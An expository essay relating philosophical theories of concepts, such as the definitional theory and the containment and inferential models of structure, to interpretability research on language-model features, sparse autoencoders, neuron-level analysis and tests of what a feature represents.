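# Philosophical theories of concepts as frameworks for reading neural network features

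## Concepts, features and two meanings of structure

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Much of this work is a search for features, which are directions in the network's internal space, or single units, that respond to something recognisable in the text. Researchers give features labels such as "dog" or "Golden Gate Bridge", which make them look a lot like concepts. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what a concept is. Some think it is a definition, while others think it is a summary of typical cases, a fragment of a theory, or a symbol with no internal structure. These views imply different things about how a "dog" feature should behave, so researchers could in principle test them against a network. Such tests require some background from both fields, which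 use several of the same words for different things.

### Concepts as mental representations

Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, an item in a particular mind that stands for something and plays a part in thinking. In *Concepts*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margolis and Laurence (2023) give the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben. Together these beliefs cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. If each belief is an inner representation with parts, the parts that recur across beliefs, such as CATHY and TALLER, are concepts. (Capitals mark the concept, as opposed to the word or the thing.) A whole belief is too big to be a concept, so *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) defines concepts as "sub-propositional mental representations".

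Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein hold that concepts are abilities rather than mental representations. On their view, to have the concept CAT is to be able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Michael Dummett argued in support of this view that positing an inner symbol doesn't help, because the symbol's own meaning would need explaining too. Others follow Gottlob Frege and identify concepts with senses, which are abstract meanings that present a thing in a certain way. Somebody can be surprised to learn that George Orwell is Eric Blair because the two names have different senses. Laurence and Margolis think the representational view can absorb much of the Fregean one, because an inner representation, like a word, may have both a sense and a referent.

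The representational view has practical appeal for someone studying networks, because a feature is also a physical item that a researcher can locate, measure and switch off. But one of Daniel Dennett's objections to the view, reported by Margolis and Laurence, also applies to networks. It may make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. Similarly, a language model might answer questions about dogs competently without having a dog feature.

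The dispute is mostly about lexical concepts, such as BIRD, which correspond to single words. BIRDS THAT EAT REDDISH WORMS IN THE EARLY MORNING HOURS plainly has structure, and the question is whether BIRD has any. A concept without structure is primitive, or atomic, and one with structure is complex. Psychologists also use "features" for components of a concept, such as "has feathers". "Attribute" is a safer word for a property that a theory lists for a category, because it leaves "feature" free for the thing inside a network.

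### What a theory of concepts has to explain

A theory of concepts has to account for categorisation, reference, combination, acquisition and sharing.

Categorisation is the psychological act of judging that something falls under a concept, as when a person sees a shape on the lawn and takes it to be a bird. It is easy to confuse with reference, because "applying a concept" can mean either. The concept BIRD refers to birds regardless of what anyone judges. Someone who takes a distant toy kite for a bird is mistaken because the concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, does not include toy kites. Laurence and Margolis regard reference as one of the most essential properties of concepts, but they deny that it alone distinguishes one concept from another. For example, TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL are different concepts even though they refer to exactly the same figures.

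Concepts also combine, as BLACK and CAT do in BLACK CAT. A person can form an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of concepts, which philosophers call the productivity of thought. The usual explanation is that the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts and how they fit together. Acquisition is the process by which a learner gains a new concept.

The representational view seems to have trouble explaining how people share concepts. Two people who disagree about grandmothers need to have the same concept, yet each has her own mental representation. Laurence and Margolis answer by distinguishing types from tokens. Two people can have separate tokens of the same type of representation, just as they can each utter a token of the same sentence. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open what makes two tokens belong to the same type, which depends a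 good deal on what structure concepts have. The same question arises for two networks, or for two training runs of the same network.

There are four competing families of theories of concepts. Definitional theorists hold that a concept encodes conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for falling under it. Prototype theorists hold that it encodes attributes that members of the category tend to have, and that a thing belongs if it has enough of them. Theory-theorists hold that a concept gets its identity from its place in a body of beliefs about its category, including causal beliefs. Atomists hold that a concept refers through some connection with things in the world, and that its identity does not depend on its relations to other concepts.

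The definitional theory, which its critics call classical, shows why it is useful to think of concepts as structured. Suppose that BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN. A learner acquires the concept by combining the two, and categorises a person by checking whether both apply. The concept refers to whoever satisfies both, whether or not she has checked correctly. The same structure therefore explains acquisition, categorisation and reference, which are three of the demands on a theory of concepts. Any rival theory has to explain them too, or show why it need not.

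### How a language model turns text into vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes this starting vector as generic. It comes to reflect the context only as it passes through the network's layers.

Each layer of a transformer, the dominant design for language models, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from the vector for "class". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately and passes its vector through a bank of simple units, the neurons. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

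hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the set of vectors that enters layer l, one for each position, h′ₗ is that set after attention has added its output, and hₗ is the set that leaves the layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this equation without some rescaling steps. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Activations are the numbers that a given text produces at a given place in the model. The model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

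### Why features are thought to be directions

The residual stream is a sum, and according to the linear representation hypothesis, its summands are features, each with a fixed direction in the space of activations. If one direction stood for French text, for example, the network would represent "strongly French" by adding a large multiple of that vector and "slightly French" by adding a small one. A researcher could measure the strength by projecting the activation onto the direction, or change it by adding or subtracting a multiple of the vector, which is called steering.

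*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the reasons that persuaded much of the field that networks represent features as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear (multiplying and adding), and a neuron that matches its input against a template naturally produces a linear representation. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a less regular encoding would take several. An older finding about word vectors also supported this view. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen".

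Barez and colleagues now treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) work for many contents, and steering along single directions often changes behaviour as expected. But other researchers have found representations that need several dimensions or form a curved surface.

None of this settles which directions should count as features. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but then a mixture of cat and car would qualify as well as cat and car. Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude, for instance, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model represented but chemists had not discovered. They settled, with little confidence, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular. Philosophers face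 a similar question about concepts when they ask why CAT should be a better candidate than CAT-OR-CAR.

### Superposition

Features often do not appear to have their own neurons, though that would be the simplest arrangement. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a small language model in which one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

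Superposition is the leading but contested explanation. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate some interference, since activating one feature looks like a slight activation of others. Interference does less harm when features are rare, because they are seldom active together.

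Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 causes an error of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the other two. The network ends with a function that turns negative numbers into zero, which removes the larger errors.

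Whether large models also use superposition is less clear, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a network has one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though the network has no features in superposition.

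Work from 2026 goes further and defends neurons as units of analysis. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons in an early vision model (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026). Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as learned dictionaries do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that short descriptions fit these neurons (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated contents at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). If these results hold up, more features will turn out to be neurons rather than oblique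 directions. Theories of concepts apply in both cases, because they concern how a representation relates to other representations and to the world, wherever it sits in the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

If features do overlap, somebody has to pull them apart. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

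x ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

In this equation, x is the activation vector at one place in the model for one token, and b is a constant vector that the SAE adds for every input. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. The vector dᵢ has length 1 and gives the direction of the i-th latent, and aᵢ is a number, zero or greater, that measures how active that latent is on this input. Σ sums over all latents, most of which contribute nothing because their aᵢ is zero.

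The SAE computes all the aᵢ in one step, as a = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ), where the matrix Wₑ and the vector bₑ hold numbers learned in training and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts these numbers, together with b and the directions dᵢ, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation x and the rebuilt one, x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The researcher chooses λ, a positive number that sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but as Barez and colleagues point out, the count does not change under tiny adjustments, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The directions must have length 1 because otherwise halving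 every aᵢ and doubling every dᵢ would halve the penalty without changing the sum.

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents closely. Many of these latents were far easier to interpret than the neurons.

The training uses no labels. People or other language models add them afterwards by reading the texts that activate a latent most and guessing what those texts have in common. A latent is therefore only a candidate feature. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of latents never or almost never activate. Some latents duplicate each other, and a general latent sometimes fails to activate where it should because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of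 features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they took the appearance of similar features in different models as some evidence that features are real.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" causes confusion because papers use it differently. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a "human-interpretable input property" that a model encodes in its activations, so features in this sense belong to the input. For example, given the token "dog", a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) instead lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits as features, all of which are units inside the model that a researcher can intervene on.

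Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found both uses of "feature" within single papers. In an influential 2020 article on vision models by Chris Olah and colleagues, the word must mean parts of a network in the sentence "Features are connected by weights", but properties of dogs or of pictures of them in a description of neurons that recognise "dog related features".

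*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that represents, and its content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle may be a neuron or a direction, and the content may be dogs, curves or French text. The paper notes that this distinction separates two lines of research that call for different evidence. The first concerns which contents a model represents, for example whether it represents causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed in text. The second concerns which vehicles carry those contents and how simple vehicles combine into complex ones.

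"Concept" also has more than one meaning. For Barez and colleagues, a concept is "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", and a feature is the corresponding geometric structure in the model. Their concept is roughly a content, whereas for Laurence and Margolis a concept is the representation itself, a vehicle together with its content. In this second sense, the philosopher's concept DOG corresponds to a network's dog feature. Asking whether DOG has structure then means asking how that feature relates to other features, which a linguist's definition of "dog" would not tell us.

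### Two models of structure

If the vector for "dog" also carries "animal", "pet" and "has four legs", the model's representation of dogs may be made up of those pieces, or it may equally be a separate item connected to them. Laurence and Margolis noticed that theorists of concepts had for years switched between two such ideas of structure, mostly without comment, and gave each a name.

On the Containment Model, a structured concept literally has other concepts as its parts, so it cannot occur unless they do. For example, nobody can have a token of DROPPED THE ACCORDION in mind without a token of ACCORDION, just as nobody can utter "Tony dropped the accordion" without uttering the word "accordion".

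On the Inferential Model, a structured concept stands in a privileged relation to other concepts, generally through a disposition to infer. RED may have COLOUR in its structure in this sense. A person can think that a thing is red without thinking of colour, as long as she is disposed to conclude that it is coloured if the question comes up.

A claim that a concept has a certain structure can therefore mean that it contains other concepts as parts or that it has inferential links to them. "BACHELOR has the structure UNMARRIED MAN" sounds like a claim about parts, and Laurence and Margolis agree that containment is the natural reading of the definitional theory, though they add in a note that it is not compulsory. One could also treat BACHELOR as a node with inferential links to UNMARRIED and MAN, and the definition would be the same. Theories of concepts differ over which other concepts belong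 to the structure. Containment and inference are two accounts of what it means to belong, so a prototype can also be either a bundle of parts or a set of links. Only atomists need not choose between these accounts, because they can allow that DOG has any number of links to other concepts while denying that these links make it the concept it is.

The two readings have different weak points. Containment clearly separates the concepts that define a concept, which are inside it, from everything merely associated with it, which is outside. But it requires the parts to occur every time the concept does. The Inferential Model is far less strict about occurrence, but it needs a way to specify which links are privileged. A man whose neighbour keeps a fierce dog may infer danger from DOG as quickly as he infers ANIMAL, but hardly anyone would count an inference based on the neighbour's dog as part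 of the concept's structure.

For a network, an occurrence of a concept would be an activation of the corresponding feature on some piece of text. Suppose that a dog feature and an animal feature are both active on the word "dog". Containment predicts this, but a reliable inferential link could also produce it, so the observation is weak evidence for either. A case where the dog feature is active and the animal feature is not would be much stronger evidence, since containment rules it out and the Inferential Model allows it. A researcher working from SAE latents would still have to show that the animal feature was really absent, because the animal latent could also be inactive if the dog latent had absorbed the animal feature.

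## Establishing what a feature represents

Before asking whether a dog feature contains an animal feature, a researcher has to check that the supposed dog feature represents dogs. Its label is a guess, usually made by a language model, and may be wrong. Even a label that correctly describes which texts activate the feature may not describe how the feature affects the model's output.

### Neurons, latents and groups

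A researcher can test a neuron, a single SAE latent, or a group of either. A neuron is part of the model itself, whereas a latent comes from an approximation, and what it covers depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Most of the field accepted this drawback because neurons looked hopeless to interpret. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project of the same year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

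Cammarata's own estimate from October 2026 is very different. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models the activation a is a product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, g and u are lists of learned weights, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can have either sign. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector, so a positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts it. Positive and negative activations can have unrelated effects, so it is reasonable to count them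 separately. But this also makes the results look cleaner, because a neuron with a different role at each sign is counted as two units with one role each.

The 90 per cent also depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. One neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on sea voyages and steam engines, and people will disagree about whether that is one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on the number. The essay's best-known example is a vision neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which Cammarata now thinks detects a V shape common to the two. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that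 researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. His objection is compatible with Cammarata's figure, since someone can know the job of nearly every neuron and still understand little about how they work together.

Tigges and colleagues supplied firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. If that is typical, a researcher can focus on a neuron's strong activations and mostly ignore the messy weak ones.

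*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep on every token. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if each neuron is readable, a full account of a single token gets much longer as models grow.

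Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons by their output vectors w, which they read with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much a small change to each number at one point in a network affects each number at a later point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages Jacobians from many token positions into one linear map per layer. Applying this map to w gives a reading of what the neuron contributes to the output. To test these readings, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, but making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

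This last result is a reason to consider groups. Arora and colleagues likewise needed a circuit of about 100 neurons to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) that latents can also work better in groups. They used vision models and photographs of birds that people had annotated with attributes such as "striped belly". An SAE may split this attribute between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies, neither of which matches the annotation well. Their procedure picks the latent that best matches the annotation, sets aside the striped-belly images on which that latent is active, and picks the best match for the rest. It stops after three latents, or earlier if another one doesn't help, and counts the group as active when any member is. These groups consistently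 matched the annotations better than the best single latent, but much less well than a simple classifier trained on the annotations, so the latents had missed some of the information about birds in the vision model.

Whether to use neurons can depend on the purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steer a model about as well as trained methods do. When a researcher compares features with theories of concepts, neurons have the advantage that any structure she finds belongs to the model and cannot be an artefact of the dictionary. But she should be ready to stop using them if the content is spread over a group of neurons or needs several dimensions.

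### When the feature is active

In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge. This latent became the standard example of a feature with a clear label.

The sensitivity of a Golden Gate Bridge latent is the share of passages about the bridge on which it is active. The test passages should include some that describe the bridge without naming it, since otherwise a latent that only detects the words "Golden Gate" would also score high. The 2024 latent also responds to pictures and to other languages, which is evidence that it does more than detect those words.

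Specificity concerns whether the latent is active only on passages about the bridge. In statistics, the word means the share of irrelevant passages on which a detector is inactive. When a subject is rare, this share can be high even if most of the detector's activations are on irrelevant passages. Suppose that one passage in 10,000 is about the bridge, and that a latent is active on 90 per cent of those and on 0.1 per cent of all others. In a million passages, it will be active on 90 of the 100 about the bridge and on about 1,000 others. It is inactive on 99.9 per cent of irrelevant passages, but only about 8 per cent of its activations are on passages about the bridge. Interpretability researchers usually care about this last figure, which statisticians call precision. Measuring it takes a large sample of ordinary text, because a small hand-picked set with as many bridge passages as others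 would make the latent look much more precise than it is.

Klotz and colleagues combine the two quantities in a standard score:

F₁ = 2PS / (P + S)

P is precision and S is sensitivity. The imaginary latent above scores about 0.15 out of 1. A researcher should also compute the score separately for strong and weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range, so false alarms among weak activations may hardly matter.

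A latent can score well by detecting something that is only correlated with the attribute. If most striped birds in a collection stand on reeds, a reed latent will match "striped belly" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to change one attribute of a photograph, for example from a solid belly to a striped one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. They checked whether the matched latents switched on for the added attribute and off for the removed one. With one common type of SAE, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better but responded less well to the edits. An equivalent test for text compares two passages that differ only in which bridge they are about.

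Another useful control is an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Klotz and colleagues found a similar problem when one existing measure of SAE quality scored an untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. On their own one-attribute test, the untrained SAE scored nearly zero, as it should.

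### What the feature causes

The Golden Gate Bridge latent became famous through steering. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) recounts that the Anthropic researchers held it at ten times its ordinary strength while Claude answered questions. Claude brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even described itself as the bridge. Raising a latent for brain sciences changed Claude's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

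These effects fit the labels, but amplifying a latent to ten times its ordinary strength puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. The experiment shows that the direction can make Claude produce text about the bridge, but Claude may mostly rely on something else when it processes ordinary text about the bridge. A researcher could test this by removing the direction at its natural strength while the model processes passages about the bridge, then checking whether the model gets worse at continuing them and whether other abilities suffer. In Yetman's example, a state seems to encode parts of speech, but if removing it only makes the model worse at telling dogs from horses, it has no role in the model's grammar.

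When removing a feature doesn't change the network's output, it is less clear whether the feature helps cause that output. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Either would have been enough to burn it down, so removing one makes no difference, although both were causes. A network may likewise have two routes to the same output, and a researcher who suspects this has to block both.

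Since 2024, researchers have begun to run steering experiments with single neurons as well as latents, and the better evaluations now include untrained controls. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to break models down completely into interpretable parts. It now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring internal activations and investigating why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). An investigator has to explain what happened in the model in one particular case, so a label that is right on average may not be good enough.

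### Automatic labels and their errors

A model can have millions of latents and neurons, too many for people to label, so a language model usually writes the label for each unit from the passages that activate it most strongly. A second language model can then test the label by using it to predict the unit's activity on new text.

The passages that activate a feature most strongly are a biased sample, so a label based on them may be too narrow, as "Titanic" is for a neuron that also responds to steam engines. The label may also be at the wrong level. Someone who saw only the top images for the vision neuron would write "cats and cars" and miss the V shape.

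Labelling tools may also mislabel a unit because they examine only the text that activates it. Cammarata's Titanic neuron appeared to have several unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool had used only the text before each activation. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in text about both computer security and the Bible. In both cases it promotes the name "John", for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label describes when the neuron is active and doesn't mention John. It is therefore safer to give a unit two labels, one for what activates it and one for what it promotes.

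Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and then describe what it represents. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model used them to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy, since even a description as loose as "American places" would probably separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random text. Using passages about Utah instead of random text would make it harder.

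In a more demanding simulation test, they switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values that another model had guessed from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the best such replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that the descriptions identified something that drives the neurons, but it doesn't rule out other causes. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second use for "tornado", which a test built on the main description could easily miss.

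### When a state counts as a representation

A unit that passes all of these tests may still not represent the bridge. Yetman complains that machine learning researchers make the question trivial by calling almost anything between a network's input and its output a representation. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something to a system: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

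The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation in language models in 2023. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A newer version of *Representation in large language models* compares Harding's account with Yetman's. They largely agree about information and use, except that Harding ties use to a particular task. Yetman thinks this is too narrow, because a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. In practice, this means trying an intervention on several tasks before concluding that a unit represents the bridge.

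Yetman measures information as mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the entropy of the state R, a measure of how widely its probability is spread over its possible values, and H(R | z) is the entropy that remains once z is known. If R and z are independent, the difference is zero. Any difference above zero satisfies the condition, so it is easy to satisfy. Even the imprecise latent described earlier does so, since a passage is roughly 800 times more likely to be about the bridge when that latent is active.

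Researchers test what information an unlabelled state carries by training a probe, for example to tell from a layer's activations whether the model was reading English or French. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might extract information that the model's own later layers could not. Failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, since another probe might succeed. Even a successful probe may have found only a correlate of the property being tested. Yetman describes a case in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. They had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements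 but not in the negated ones.

Showing that a network uses the information it encodes requires an intervention, and Yetman's best example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from its activations whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. They then added a vector that changed one square in the activations from the opponent's to the current player's. The network then predicted moves that fitted the altered board, so its later layers were using the information as information about the board. An intervention that only made the predictions worse would have been much weaker evidence, because almost any damage does that. Harding points out that the same state may carry several contents, so we can't always tell from a change in behaviour which one was responsible.

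Philosophers disagree about misrepresentation. One tradition, going back to Fred Dretske, treats information as factive, so a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something required carrying information in this sense, a state could never be wrong. Mutual information avoids the problem, because a smoke detector can carry plenty of it and still give false alarms. Harding's third criterion is that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), consider this criterion redundant for their purposes because they already ask how accurate a state is. Yetman rejects it. A driver with an accurate map will consistently get lost if she always holds it upside down, and a driver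 whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well if she stays on them.

Yetman's examples show that accuracy and success do not always go together, but not that a representation can exist without the possibility of error. Comparing features with concepts requires that possibility, because people can misapply a concept, as when they mistake a toy kite for a bird. If a feature represented whatever activated it, it could never misrepresent anything, and it would lack an extension in the sense that theories of concepts try to explain.

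The Othello-GPT experiment is some evidence that networks can misrepresent. After the intervention, the network's activations encoded a board that the moves had not produced, and the network chose its next moves to fit that board. Errors that arise without intervention are harder to interpret. Suppose that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active on a passage about the Bay Bridge. The latent may be misrepresenting the Bay Bridge, or it may represent both bridges and have too narrow a label. The model's later output can help decide between these. If the model says that the bridge in the passage leads to Marin County, where the Golden Gate Bridge leads, and stops saying so when the researcher removes the latent's direction, it has probably mistaken one bridge for the other. If it correctly says that the bridge leads to Oakland, "San Francisco bridges" is the more likely label.

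## Testing whether features work like definitions

Suppose a researcher has good evidence that a feature represents bachelors and wants to know which conditions make it active. According to the definitional theory, a concept has a fixed list of conditions, and a thing falls under the concept only if it meets them all. Few psychologists still hold this theory, but it makes sharper predictions about features than its rivals do.

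### Semantic markers

The theory goes back at least to John Locke, who described the idea of gold as a collection of simpler ideas, such as yellowness, great weight and fusibility, and thought that all complex ideas were ultimately made up of simple ones. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor produced an influential modern version in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963). They asked what a dictionary would have to contain for someone to work out the meaning of any sentence from it. Their entries contain semantic markers, which are general components such as HUMAN and MALE that recur throughout the vocabulary, and distinguishers, which hold whatever is peculiar to one sense of one word. In its usual sense, "bachelor" has the markers HUMAN and MALE and a distinguisher meaning "who has never married". The word can also mean a young male fur seal without a mate in the breeding season, and the entry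 for that sense has ANIMAL in place of HUMAN.

In 1972 Katz gave CHAIR ten markers, including ARTEFACT, PORTABLE and SEAT FOR ONE. If these are parts of the concept, they explain why "There is a chair in the room" guarantees that there is an artefact in the room. This explanation relies on the idea of truth in virtue of meaning, which W. V. O. Quine doubted. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers a similar account of "king" in language models.

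The theory also explains reference and combination with the same operation, intersection. A concept's extension is the set of things that meet all its conditions, and BLACK CAT refers to whatever is both black and a cat. Someone who has the concepts BLACK and CAT needs nothing else to know what the combination refers to. Some phrases need a modified condition, such as "small for an elephant" in SMALL ELEPHANT, because a small elephant is not a small thing.

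### Why most theorists gave up on definitions

Hardly anyone has found a definition that works. Fodor tried to define the verb "paint", allowing the noun "paint" in the definition. Covering something with paint is not enough, because an exploding paint factory may cover spectators with paint without painting them. Requiring an agent does not help, since someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers her shoes has not painted them. Requiring the agent to intend to cover the surface does not help either, because Michelangelo intended to cover the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. Nor is it enough for this to be the agent's main intention, because whenever Michelangelo dipped his brush, his main intention was to cover its tip with paint, and he was not painting his brush. Even the definition of BACHELOR is doubtful,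 because people hesitate to call the Pope a bachelor.

Laurence and Margolis reply that saying Michelangelo was painting his brush may be odd rather than false. The philosopher Georges Rey replies more generally that people recognise counterexamples so reliably that they may be following tacit rules they cannot state, as speakers do with grammar. If Rey is right, a network is a promising place to look for definitions, because a researcher can inspect its internal states directly.

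Experiments on how people process words have not found evidence of definitions either. Walter Kintsch had people listen to a sentence for its meaning while waiting for a particular speech sound. People react to the sound more slowly after a rare word, presumably because rare words take more work to process. Kintsch tested whether words with complex definitions have the same effect. If CONVINCE means CAUSE TO BELIEVE and so contains BELIEVE, "convinced" should take more work than "believed", but people reacted just as quickly after both. Defenders of definitions can answer that the mind stores a familiar definition as a single chunk. They can also adopt the Inferential Model, on which CONVINCE can occur without BELIEVE, so the result counts mainly against containment.

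The theory also predicts that learners have the parts of a concept before they have the whole. Eve Clark proposed in 1973 that a child first understands "brother" as something like "boy" and adds SIBLING later. That is plausible for "brother", but Locke's definition of LIE includes a speaker, affirmation and signs that stand for ideas, and it is hard to believe that children master all of these before they understand lies.

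Fodor's residuum problem concerns concepts that seem to have only part of a definition. Anything red is coloured, just as any bachelor is a man. We can add UNMARRIED to MAN to get BACHELOR, but there is no independent condition we can add to COLOURED to get RED. The entailment from RED to COLOURED therefore doesn't come from a full definition, and perhaps other entailments of this kind don't either.

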